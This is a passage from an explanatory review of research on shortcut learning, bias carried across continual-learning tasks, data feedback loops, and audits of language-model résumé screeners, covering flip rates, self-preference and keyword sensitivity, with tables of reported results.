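Hermann and colleagues worked with images and lists of numbers, which left open whether language models pick up writing style in the same way. To test this, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, had a large language model rewrite Yelp reviews in a formal or a casual register. In the training data, the share of formal reviews rose by 25 percentage points with each star, from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star reviews. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the rating. It was right 60.8% of the time on new reviews with the same pattern, and 41.5% of the time when the researchers reversed the pattern so that formal writing went with low ratings.

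The drop was larger on short texts that expressed one of four emotions. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 30.2% when the planted feature was register, and from 73.7% to 18.7% when the planted styles were imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway. Random guessing among four emotions would give 25%, which is more than 18.7%, so the model was probably following the style to the wrong answer.

These figures overstate the likely loss from a fading correlation, because they come from a full reversal, whereas the template in the opening case only stopped being informative. BERT is also very different from current models. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters too, and found that larger models were not always more resistant to shortcuts. No model resisted every kind of shortcut they planted, and no training method designed to prevent shortcut learning worked against every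 kind.

Grammar alone can also become a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models from the open OLMo-2 family on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. For example, statements linking a place to its country all followed one pattern, and those linking an artist to a genre followed another. The wording was bland ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with") so that it gave no hint of the type of fact. The models had to fill in the missing name.

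The instruction-tuned models answered 92% to 94% of the prompts correctly when each type of fact appeared in its usual pattern. When the researchers put the same facts into a pattern that belonged to another type, accuracy dropped to between 40% and 51%. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had the largest drop, from 94% to 40%. When the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with antonyms, which should have changed the meaning of the prompt, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time.

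Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not trained on their synthetic dataset. On a sentiment task, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model fell from 85% to 48% when the researchers swapped in synonyms and used a sentence pattern from a different kind of task. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both conditions, but its accuracy fell from 67% to 22% on the prompts with antonyms. The effect therefore exists outside the synthetic dataset but is much less consistent there.

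This matters for résumés because parsers usually preserve phrasing. A screener fine-tuned on past applications could learn to associate a sentence pattern with success, even if the parser removes fonts and margins. But these experiments involve only one round of training, so they do not show how further updates would affect that association.

### A shortcut that changes with every task

In continual learning, researchers train one machine learning model on a sequence of tasks without starting over for each one. This is the closest laboratory counterpart to a screener that an employer updates every quarter, at least when the employer keeps training the existing model instead of fitting a new one.

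In *Continual Feature Selection*, Lesort (2022) trained neural networks on ten tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish pictures of means of transport (including horses) from pictures of other animals. Lesort added a tiny coloured square at a random place in each training image, using one colour per class and a new pair of colours for each task. The test images had no squares. The class could therefore be predicted from the object in every task, but from a given pair of colours only in the training images of one task.

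When every training image had a square, a network trained on the first task was almost perfect on images with squares and close to chance on images without them. As the colours changed several times over the sequence of tasks, networks sometimes found a good solution but easily lost it again. On average, the methods Lesort tried stayed below 70% accuracy on the clean test images, while a model trained without any squares reached 96.73%.

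Lesort also ran versions in which only 25%, 50% or 75% of the training images had a square. The two simplest methods, plain fine-tuning and replay, did best. Fine-tuning just continues training on the new data, while replay mixes in stored examples from earlier tasks. Some methods designed to ignore unstable features had beaten both when every image had a square, but they had no advantage here. Perhaps the images without a square were enough to make the network learn about the object itself.

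Successful applicants with plain résumés could do the same for a screener, because the template cannot account for their success. A screener that favours the template makes such people rarer in its training data. This feedback loop would move an employer from conditions in which simple updating worked towards those in which it failed. Lesort's experiment does not test this step, because its networks did not select their own data.

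Lesort calls a feature "locally spurious" if it predicts the label within one task but not across the whole sequence. The careers-office template fits this description because it was a decent guide in spring but useless by autumn. To show that such features cause errors even without forgetting, Lesort trained a classifier on five groups of classes in turn and froze the part for each group before moving on, which made forgetting impossible. The classifier did well when choosing only within a group, but much worse when choosing among all the classes.

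Some of that drop was unavoidable, because choosing among more classes is harder. Lesort therefore ran the same comparison with a simple method that assigns each image to the nearest class average and selects no features. That method's accuracy fell much less. The trained classifier had evidently learned features that distinguished the classes it saw together but did little to distinguish them from the rest.

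Replay avoids this problem because the model trains on old and new cases together, much as pooling data from several quarters dilutes an unusual quarter. Starting from a network trained on trusted images also helped, but only in the experiment with coloured squares, where that network had already learned to ignore such marks. It did not prevent the errors in the five-group experiment.

### Old bias in new tasks, and new bias in old ones

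Replay is one way to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Other methods protect the network's parameters directly. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) examines what these methods do when part of what the network learned earlier was a bias.

The main dataset had 100 classes of objects, split evenly into ten tasks. In a biased task, half of the classes appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in greyscale, with a ratio of up to 99 to 1. In an unbiased task, every class appeared equally often in colour and greyscale.

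They measured bias with the bias-flipped misclassification rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong when only the misleading feature is changed (for example, by turning a colour image grey). If a model is right about 800 images and the change makes it wrong about 200 of them, the rate is 25%. This is similar to the flip rate for screeners, which is the share of pairwise decisions that change when only the presentation of the applications changes. But the bias-flipped rate leaves out images that the model misclassified from the start, so a poor model can have a low rate, and the rate needs to be read together with accuracy.

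In one set of experiments, networks learned two tasks in sequence. The second task was always unbiased, and only the bias in the first varied. Networks usually relied more on the misleading feature in the second task if the first had been biased. Plain fine-tuning carried over some of the bias. Methods that protect old knowledge usually carried over more, and stronger protection increased the effect.

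Elastic weight consolidation, one of these methods, estimates how important each parameter was for the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. Lesort had already pointed out that if the network solved the old task using a misleading feature, the method treats the parameters that detect this feature as important and preserves them. It has no information to distinguish them from parameters that detect the object.

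Learning a biased task can also make a network more biased on a task it learned earlier. Lee and colleagues reversed the design, training a network on an unbiased first task and then on a second task whose bias varied, before testing it on the first task again. Plain fine-tuning did worst because the new training could alter parameters that the first task also used. Freezing the network after the first task minimized the effect, but the network then learned little from the second. A method called PackNet prevents backward transfer by fixing the parameters used by earlier tasks.

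The pattern had exceptions. In a dataset of faces, where the task was to tell young people from old and the misleading feature was gender, plain fine-tuning did not always carry the first task's bias forward. A dataset where the misleading feature was a watermark showed almost no backward transfer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the network there was assigning images to the newest classes regardless of the watermark.

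An employer could face both problems if it used one screener for several kinds of job. Suppose it trains the screener on accountants and later updates it on graphic designers, for whom an attractive layout does correlate with success. If the update is very flexible, the screener may start to favor accountants with attractive layouts too. A strong penalty on changes would limit this, but it would also preserve any shortcut the screener had learned from the accountants.

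Lee and colleagues also tested longer sequences. When only the first of ten tasks was biased, networks still showed more colour bias in the tenth task than networks with an unbiased start. The difference was largest for methods that favoured stability. The lasting bias resembles the slow fading of a shock when λ is high, except that here it persists because the training method resists change.

Biases also accumulated. In sequences of five tasks, the more biased tasks the network learned first, the more biased it was on the last task, which was unbiased. When the first of three face tasks linked youth to gender and the second linked it to smiling, the network showed more of both biases in the third, which contained neither. By analogy, a screener could keep one year's preference for a template and add the next year's preference for a certain phrase.

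To reduce the bias, Lee and colleagues stored a small set of images with equal numbers from every class and from both groups, such as colour and greyscale. After the last task, they retrained only the network's final layer on this set. The final layer turns features into a decision, so retraining it can reduce the weight on colour without changing the earlier layers. The table gives averages over ten tasks with random levels of colour bias, using 2,000 stored images, or 20 per class.

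| Training method | Accuracy before and after retraining the last layer | Bias-flipped misclassification rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.5% → 47.4% | 52.0% → 30.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 35.6% → 49.3% | 46.7% → 28.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting, which penalises departures from the earlier model | 59.6% → 66.9% | 28.0% → 16.8% |
| Replay | 60.8% → 65.0% | 25.5% → 17.6% |
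| PackNet | 47.5% → 49.4% | 34.0% → 29.2% |

Both measures improved for every method, which is unusual for a technique that reduces bias. Part of the accuracy gain probably came from the stored images themselves, which helped the network recover classes it had forgotten. That would explain why plain fine-tuning, which causes the most forgetting, gained the most.

The results on faces were weaker. The researchers couldn't change only the gender in a photograph, so they measured the accuracy gap between men and women within each class. With replay, this gap shrank from 37.5 to 30.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.0%. With elastic weight consolidation, the gap shrank from 36.3 to 32.7 points, but results varied between runs by 10 points or more, so the change may be noise.

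Lee and colleagues acknowledge that retraining the last layer does not remove the bias from the underlying features. The best rate in the table is still 16.8%. The technique also requires someone to label which cases have the misleading feature. An employer could easily label cases that use a known template, but "polished prose" has no clear boundary, and people can't label a shortcut they haven't noticed.

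### A planted patch that acted as a distractor

Earlier training can also make a network less susceptible to a new misleading feature. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu and Shi, 2025) introduces the Einstellung Rigidity Index, designed to detect networks that keep relying on previously learned patterns. Its name comes from the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a familiar method prevents people from finding a better one. The index compares a network that learns one task and then a second with a network that learns only the second.

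The index consists of three measures:

- Adaptation delay is the number of passes through the new data that the experienced network needs to reach a set accuracy, minus the number that the fresh network needs. A negative value means that the experienced network got there sooner.
- Performance deficit is the fresh network's final accuracy minus the experienced network's, on images that contain the suspected shortcut.
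- Relative suboptimal feature reliance shows which network depends more on the shortcut. For each network, one subtracts its accuracy with the shortcut hidden from its accuracy with the shortcut visible. The measure is the experienced network's result minus the fresh network's.

The warning sign is that an experienced network learns much faster, ends up at least as accurate, and depends more on the shortcut. Part of its apparent skill then comes from the shortcut.

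Gu and Shi first trained networks on eight broad image categories without any planted feature. They then added four new categories and put a small magenta patch in the top left corner of every image from two of them. They hid the patch by covering it with a black square. Their text is inconsistent about the sign of the performance deficit, so the figures below come from their summary of results. All the figures are for the two categories with the patch.

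| Network | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch hidden | Performance deficit (points) | Relative reliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh network | 62.8% | 60.8% | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.0% | 69.5% | 2.8 | −11.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60.6% | 69.1% | 2.2 | −10.5 |
| Gradient Projection Memory | 60.2% | 69.4% | 2.6 | −11.2 |
| Replay of stored images | 60.1% | 67.6% | 2.7 | −9.5 |
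| Replay of generated images | 38.1% | 50.2% | 24.7 | −14.1 |

The patch was a distractor for the experienced networks, which did 7.5 to 12.1 points better without it. The fresh network did slightly worse without it. The experienced networks also learned the new categories faster than the fresh network, except for the one that replayed generated images, which never reached 60% accuracy. Gu and Shi conclude that the networks were not reusing a shortcut.

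The networks had little to gain from using the patch in this design. Both categories had the same patch, so it could narrow an image down to those two categories but not distinguish between them. Even the fresh network gained just 2 points from it, less than the variation between the four runs. A patch unique to one category would have been more useful to the networks.

This result differs from that of Lee and colleagues, who found that experience made bias worse. That may be because their first task contained the bias, while Gu and Shi's first phase was clean. Lesort's result with the trusted starting network is consistent with this explanation. Together, the three results suggest that earlier training protects a model from a new shortcut if the earlier data were sound, but carries an old shortcut forward if they were not. Nobody has tested this on text, including job applications.

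### Models that label their own training data

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the data for each task. A screener whose shortlists become training labels helps to create its own data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a simple version of this in *Data Feedback Loops*. They started with a model trained on human-labelled examples. In each round, they added m new examples labelled by people and k others labelled by the current model, then trained a new model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

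Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far bias can grow. It depends on δ, the largest amount by which a newly trained model's bias differs from the bias in its training data. A training method with a small δ is "consistently calibrated", which means that its models reproduce the proportions they were trained on. The total amplification can never exceed

δ · (m + k)/m

provided that δ does not increase as the dataset grows and that the mix of inputs stays the same.

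To derive the limit, suppose the loop has settled and the training data have an excess bias x compared with purely human labels. The human-labelled share of new data, m/(m + k), has no excess. The model-labelled share, k/(m + k), has an excess of x + δ, because the model adds δ to the bias it learned. The mixture stays at x only if x = k/(m + k) · (x + δ), which gives x = δ·k/m. The model's own excess is x + δ, or δ·(m + k)/m.

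The result has the same form as b/(1 − λ) in the hiring equation, with δ in place of the recruiters' taste and the model-labelled share in place of λ. If a screener adds 2 points of bias with each retraining, and recruiters make one in five decisions without seeing its score, the bias can reach 10 points. If they make half the decisions independently, it can reach 4.

The first experiment used a set of images, half of which showed dogs, and measured bias as any excess in the share that the model labelled as dogs. After 90 rounds, that share had risen by 0.8 points when the model labelled 80% of new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy also rose steadily, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset grew to ten times its original size, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias.

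The results were much worse in a dataset of people doing various activities. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities, such as cooking, in which 60% to 80% of the people had the label "female". The average was about 70%, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when most of the labels came from the model and 95% when half did. With δ at 20 points, the theoretical limit is above 100% in both cases, so it rules nothing out. Most of the increase, 20 points out of 25 to 27, came from the first round of training, before there was any feedback. For activities with mostly male labels, predictions drifted toward "male".

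Whether a feedback loop amplifies bias depends heavily on how the model turns probabilities into labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but the pictures don't show which. If the model always chooses the more likely label, it labels all of them nurses, and the next dataset contains too many nurses. If the model instead assigns labels at random, choosing "nurse" two thirds of the time, it makes more mistakes about individuals but preserves the overall proportions.

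They found this difference in generated text too. Over 13 rounds, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences that then became training data for the next round's model. When the model searched for the most probable continuation, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which is more than the theoretical limit allowed. When it sampled from its probabilities, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Toxicity, which they measured with a separate classifier, did not grow under either procedure.

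Taori and Hashimoto tried to stabilise the first procedure by training the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data. This reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, which supports their explanation. However, it is not a practical remedy, because it also made the model much worse at predicting unseen text. Perplexity (a measure of error for which lower is better) rose from 32 to 599.

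A screener with a cut-off score behaves like the model that always chooses the more likely label. If 60% of template users and 40% of other applicants would do well, and the screener has no other information about them, a cut-off at 50% accepts every template user and rejects everyone else. If these decisions then become training labels, the difference between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 100. Real screeners have more information, which makes the increase smaller, but applications near the cut-off often look much alike.

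### People who change their applications while the model updates

Taori and Hashimoto keep the inputs fixed, as if nobody reacted to the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users*, let rejected people seek recourse, which means making changes to get a better decision next time. In hiring, this could mean taking a course or just rewriting the résumé. Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, had already simulated such responses and concluded that recourse by some people can put others at a hidden disadvantage, because it shifts the data and then the model.

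In each round of the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a random selection of rejected people change their features to raise their scores with as little effort as possible. The model then scores everyone, accepts a fixed number of the top scorers (half of all people, in the experiments), and labels the rest as rejected. It retrains on these labels, without any record of whether the accepted people turned out well.

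Liu and colleagues show that, with a logistic model, people change each feature in proportion to its weight divided by the difficulty of changing it. This matches the earlier result for applicants who polish their writing. People put the most effort into features that are easy to change and have a high weight, so applicants would change a template before a professional qualification.

Because the number of places is fixed, many applicants who improve their features are still rejected. Each rejection adds a record that pairs better features with the label "rejected", so the next model learns to associate that level with rejection. It then gives lower scores to the original population, which Liu and colleagues call a higher standard. In their analysis, the standard can also drop in some rounds, for example when a successful newcomer displaces someone with a much lower value on the feature.

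They ran the simulation on one synthetic dataset and two sets of real credit records, with simulated responses in each case. To track the standard, they regularly applied the current model to people from the original population who had changed nothing. At the start, the ratio of accepted to rejected people in this group was generally above 0.5. After a few rounds, it was close to zero in most set-ups. The highest value was about 0.25, meaning the model accepted about one person in five.

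Recourse was also unreliable. The next logistic model rejected between 31% and 34% of the people who had changed their features. A small neural network rejected between 46% and 65%, because it shifted more from round to round. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) describes the same problem for employers or lenders who tell rejected applicants what to improve. If enough people follow the advice and reapply, an updated model may no longer accept the recommended features.

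Liu and colleagues tried a different acceptance rule, which adds some randomness and favours people whose features are less common among the high scorers. With the logistic model on one of the credit datasets, this cut the average cost of recourse from 0.98 to 0.48 on their scale, but the share of people whose changes failed rose from 34% to 43%. Combining the rule with a penalty on recent changes to the model worked better for the neural network, where the cost fell from 1.24 to 0.26 and the failure rate barely changed.

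The simulation is an extreme case because the model learns only from its own rankings. Performance records or recruiters' independent judgments would add outside information that could stop the standard from rising. A higher standard is not necessarily a fault, since applicants may have learned useful skills rather than only copied a template. Liu and colleagues do not give the simulated people an underlying ability that some changes improve and others leave unchanged, so their results cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

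## Audits of résumé screeners: same qualifications, different presentation

An auditor doesn't need a screener's code or training data to test whether it responds to presentation. The auditor submits two versions of one application that contain the same evidence of competence but differ in layout, length or phrasing, then compares the results. Since the qualifications are the same, any difference in the results must come from the presentation or from random variation in the screener's output. Economists have long used a similar method to study discrimination by employers, sending out matched fictitious applications under different names.

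The laboratory researchers planted a misleading feature and checked whether a model would learn it. Auditors start with a finished model or a commercial product and measure how it behaves. They can detect sensitivity to presentation in systems that people use, but they usually can't tell how the sensitivity arose.

### Validity and flip rate

A score of 78 is good or bad only relative to other applicants' scores, so auditors often compare applicants in pairs. If they know which applicant in each pair is stronger, they can measure validity as the share of pairs in which the stronger applicant scores higher. They measure the flip rate by rewriting both applications in the same way, scoring them again and counting the decisions that change.

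In this invented example, the first score in each cell belongs to the stronger candidate:

| Pair | Original scores | Scores after rewriting | Does the decision flip? | Is the stronger candidate ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85, 70 | 80, 70 | No | Yes, both times |
| B | 80, 75 | 75, 75 | Yes | Yes, then a tie |
| C | 70, 75 | 80, 75 | Yes | No, then yes |
| D | 60, 65 | 55, 70 | No | No, both times |

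Validity is 0.5 both before and after the rewrite, because the stronger candidate leads in two of the four pairs each time. An employer who checked only validity would conclude that the rewrite made no difference, but it changed the result in half of the pairs, a flip rate of 50%. The flip rate doesn't measure errors, because the flip in pair C corrected a mistake, while in pair D the screener ranked the weaker candidate first both times.

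### Seventeen occupations and five versions of each résumé

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) measured validity and flip rate on the same candidates. They chose 17 occupations from O\*NET, a database of job requirements, and wrote a scoring rubric for each from its skills, knowledge and core tasks. For each occupation they invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. The resulting 102 profiles differed in relevant skills, years of experience and strength of achievements. They fixed these facts before producing any résumé text.

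They then produced five versions of each résumé. The first was the original, which used bullet points. The second added redundant summary language, the third turned the bullets into paragraphs, and the fourth had the tone and fluency of AI-polished prose. The fifth imitated the errors software can make when it extracts text from a page, with some lines out of order.

A rewrite can easily add or lose a qualification, so every version had to pass an automatic check before scoring. The check rejected any résumé that omitted a required fact, mentioned a skill the profile did not support, or revealed the candidate's tier. Of the 510 versions, 505 passed. A rule-based check like this may still miss a change of emphasis, such as "helped with" becoming "drove".

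The language models scored each résumé separately, so the order of two résumés in a prompt could not affect the result. Six candidates per occupation make 15 pairs, or 255 across all occupations. After the exclusions, Chen and Xiao had 1,000 comparisons between the decision on a pair's original résumés and the decision on another version of the same pair's résumés.

| System | Validity | Flip rate | Kendall's τ |
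|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 0.488 | 4.0% | 0.992 |
| TF–IDF (keyword matching) | 0.476 | 5.2% | 0.979 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat template | 0.781 | 29.6% | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, raw prompt | 0.622 | 35.7% | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.644 | 41.4% | 0.630 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.611 | 31.1% | 0.732 |
| Gemma-2-2B, chat template | 0.576 | 45.6% | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 37.7% | 0.682 |
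| Llama-3.2-3B, chat template | 0.551 | 28.5% | 0.762 |

A chat template is the fixed format in which a model received conversations during its training. Using it instead of a raw prompt raised the validity of Llama-3.1-8B by 16 points, and the two smaller models that Chen and Xiao tested this way improved even more. An employer could considerably change a screener's quality through a setting that most recruiters have never heard of. The template did not solve the problem of instability, however, since it lowered the flip rate for both Llama models but raised it for Gemma, from 36.3% to 45.6%.

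BM25 and TF–IDF are formulas from search engines that score a document by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. Their low flip rates are weak evidence that they screen well, because Chen and Xiao deliberately kept many of the rubric's phrases in every version, which left the keyword methods nearly the same matches to count each time. The keyword methods' validity was no better than chance. Chen and Xiao also ran a simple program that matched the rubric's phrases and the years of experience exactly. It had perfect validity and a flip rate of zero, but only because they had built it around the facts that defined the candidates.

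Chen and Xiao call the flips reversals, but their formula also counts a change to or from a tie. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same people, helps show how much this matters. It is 1 when the order is identical and −1 when it is fully reversed. Without ties, a flip rate of 29.6% for Llama-3.1-8B would have produced a τ of about 0.41, but the actual figure was 0.755. For Mistral, the corresponding numbers are 0.17 and 0.63. Many of the flips were therefore probably ties that formed or broke, and complete reversals were rarer than the flip rates imply, although a broken tie can still decide who gets the last interview.

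Some of the flips may also be random. Chen and Xiao don't report how often decisions flip when an unchanged résumé is scored twice. That rate would be zero if the models always gave the same answer to the same text.

For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they break the flips down by type of change:

| Change | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Layout damage | 47.2% |
| AI-polished prose | 40.4% |
| Paragraphs instead of bullets | 38.0% |
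| Added wordiness | 25.2% |

Chen and Xiao present this only as an illustration, since Qwen was not clearly better than keyword matching at recognising the stronger candidate. They do not claim that the order would hold for other models. They also call their confidence intervals pilot-scale evidence, because the study covered only 17 occupations. All the candidates were synthetic, and all the language models were open, with at most 8 billion parameters.

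### Models that choose their own prose

Chen and Xiao gave both candidates in each pair the same kind of rewrite. A screener that added ten points for polished prose would have added them to both, so no decision would have flipped. To detect a consistent preference for one style, an auditor has to compare candidates presented in different styles.

Researchers varied how résumés presented the same qualifications to test for self-preference, the tendency of a language model to favour text it wrote itself. They took résumés that job seekers had written before language models came into wide use and kept the 2,245, across 24 occupational categories, that had a usable summary section. Nine language models each wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words from the rest of each résumé. Each model then acted as the screener and chose between its own summary and the original, shown in random order.

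The measure of bias is the gap between how often a model chooses its own summary and how often it chooses the human-written one. If those rates are 91% and 9%, the gap is 82 percentage points. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points.

The models' summaries might have been better written, so the researchers tried to allow for quality in two ways. First, they used a regression to compare the two summaries in each pair, controlling for length, vocabulary, grammar, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The gap was still 67 to 82 points for the larger models. It was 28 points for Mistral-7B and 12 for Llama-3.2-3B, and there was no gap for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B.

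Second, they recruited online workers to judge which summary was better, with three people for each comparison. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B still chose their own summaries over human-written ones that the workers had preferred. This is useful evidence that quality did not explain the whole gap, but the panel was small and its members did not have to be recruiters.

The main design has a weakness that neither check fully removes. The models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, but as screeners they saw only the two summaries. In one example, the human summary described a friendly, analytical person who wanted a customer-service job. Several of the models' versions added a degree, a second language and customer-satisfaction results. A screener could therefore reasonably prefer one of those versions because it contained more evidence of competence.

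In a follow-up test that deals with this better, the researchers asked each model to polish the existing human summary without adding or removing any claim. Based on the regression coefficients, the adjusted gap fell from 82 to about 49 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 69 for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 72 to 64 for DeepSeek-V3. These smaller gaps are a fairer estimate of the effect of presentation, but they are still large. A 49-point gap means that GPT-4o chose the polished version about three times out of four.

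"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for the effect. When choosing between two models' summaries, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's after the controls. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed no clear preference in the main test. Comparisons with the human judgements found no statistically significant self-preference between models. Much of the advantage over human writing may therefore come from a general preference for the kind of prose language models produce.

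### A simulated shortlist

The researchers also simulated shortlisting in each of the 24 occupational categories. They entered five candidates twice each, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the screening model. The model then chose four finalists from the ten entries. They repeated this 30 times per category with each of three models. An unbiased screener would choose two entries of each kind on average.

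Across the categories, entries with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobile work. At 60%, these entries filled about 2.5 of the four places if the figure is a relative increase, or 3.5 if it is a gap in percentage points, as in the pairwise tests.

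Real applicants would have used many different tools, or none. The simulation also gave the screener only summaries, and the effect could be smaller when the screener reads a whole work history as well.

The researchers suggest that self-preference could produce a "lock-in" over repeated hiring cycles, with applicants adopting the dominant model's style and so adding to its advantage. This is conjecture, because the simulation did not let applicants or employers respond to earlier results. As with the template, the advantage would disappear if every applicant adopted the same style, and an employer could also switch to another screening model. A given screener would change only if someone trained it on the shortlists.

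### Two attempts to reduce self-preference

The researchers tried two ways of reducing the bias. First, they told the model in the prompt to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text and to judge only the quality of the content. Second, they took a majority vote among the model and two others, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which had shown little or no self-preference.

| Gap in favour of the model's own summary (points) | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
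|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The instruction is easy to add, but it reduced the gap by only 17% for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 62% for Llama-3.3-70B, so an employer could not count on it without testing the model it uses. The vote's reductions were larger and more consistent, ranging from 60% to 71%.

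Random voting by the two small models would account for much of that improvement. If each chose by coin toss, they would agree half the time and outvote the large model. The other half of the time they would disagree, and the large model would decide. This would halve the gap, from 82 to 41 points in GPT-4o's case. The panel did better than that, but the calculation shows that added noise can narrow the gap and be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

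Noise would weaken the large model's judgement of candidates in the same way. The experiment could not measure this loss, because the two summaries in each pair described the same person, so neither candidate was stronger. On Chen and Xiao's benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B had a validity of only 0.551, so giving it a vote could make the panel worse at picking the stronger candidate. Before using such a panel, an employer would need to test it on candidates who differ in ability.

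### Do stronger models rank candidates better?

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran that kind of test on larger and more recent models. They collected 186 job descriptions from the recruitment site Greenhouse and had language models write a base résumé that met every requirement of a given job. They made stronger candidates by adding one, two or three of the employer's preferred qualifications, and weaker ones by removing the same number of required qualifications. The correct order was therefore known without asking a recruiter, who might also misjudge it.

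They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé and giving the two versions different signals of race and gender. The screener could choose a candidate or abstain. The correct response was to choose the stronger candidate in an unequal pair and to abstain on an equal one. The ranges below give the results for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | Validity, one qualification apart | Validity, three apart | Share of equal pairs on which it abstained (software engineering) |
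|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The best models rarely missed a difference of three qualifications but still made errors when candidates were closely matched. Most of these errors were abstentions (93% for the median model). Abstentions are fairly harmless if a recruiter reviews the undecided cases, but if the system has to rank everyone, something other than qualifications will break the tie.

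Llama 3.3 70B did well on equal pairs partly because it abstained so readily, and it often failed to choose the stronger candidate in unequal pairs. Llama 3.1 8B abstained too rarely, choosing a candidate in 82% of the equal pairs. Those pairs differed in both wording and demographic signals, so the result doesn't show which of the two swayed the model, or which groups gained or lost. Castleman and colleagues also found that some of the models' explanations cited "better formatting" when the résumés had similar formatting, so a screener's explanation is weak evidence of what influenced its score.

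Rewording the prompt also changed some results. After a person rephrased it, Gemma 3 12B's validity on software-engineering jobs fell from 0.96 to 0.69, and its abstention rate on pairs of equally qualified candidates rose from 37% to 89%. GPT-5's validity stayed at 0.94. Employers who edit their prompts could cause shifts like Gemma's without noticing.

Castleman and colleagues found lower validity on real résumés. They took anonymous ones posted on Reddit and added or removed qualifications as before. For software engineers, average validity was 0.09 lower than on the synthetic résumés, and the models abstained more often when they should have chosen. A high score on this benchmark is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good screener.

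### Keywords without experience

A screener can also respond to job-related words whether or not they describe relevant experience. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested this in mid-2025 on 13 models from the free versions of eight AI platforms, several of which offered both a fast and a slow model.

Webster first asked each model to rate three résumés, one each for jobs in finance, human resources (HR) and fraud prevention, against every job. For the HR job, ChatGPT's fast model gave the HR résumé 83 out of 100, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok's fast model gave the same résumés 92, 92 and 89. Across all the jobs, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings and none in Grok's.

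The second test used two résumés from service industry workers, neither of whom had the experience to be a finance director. One was well written and claimed no finance experience. The other was full of finance terms in absurd contexts, such as having overheard people talk about working capital. The keywords raised the average rating from 15 to 92 on Grok and from 10 to 89.5 on the slow model of Mistral's LeChat. They had no effect on the fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and ChatGPT's output described the second résumé as satire or an incoherent imitation.

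These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they come from a single pair of résumés, each submitted three times. The résumés also differed in content, so the test did not separate the effect of presentation from that of evidence of competence. It shows that some screeners score a profession's vocabulary as if it were evidence of having done the work. Matching an application's text more closely to the job post, known as tailoring, could raise its score from such a screener even when the applicant had nothing relevant to add.

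Webster also uses Grok to warn that equal treatment does not show competence. A model that rates nearly everyone about 90 will show little bias between groups and would have a low flip rate, but neither result would make it useful for choosing a finance director.

### File formats and embedded links

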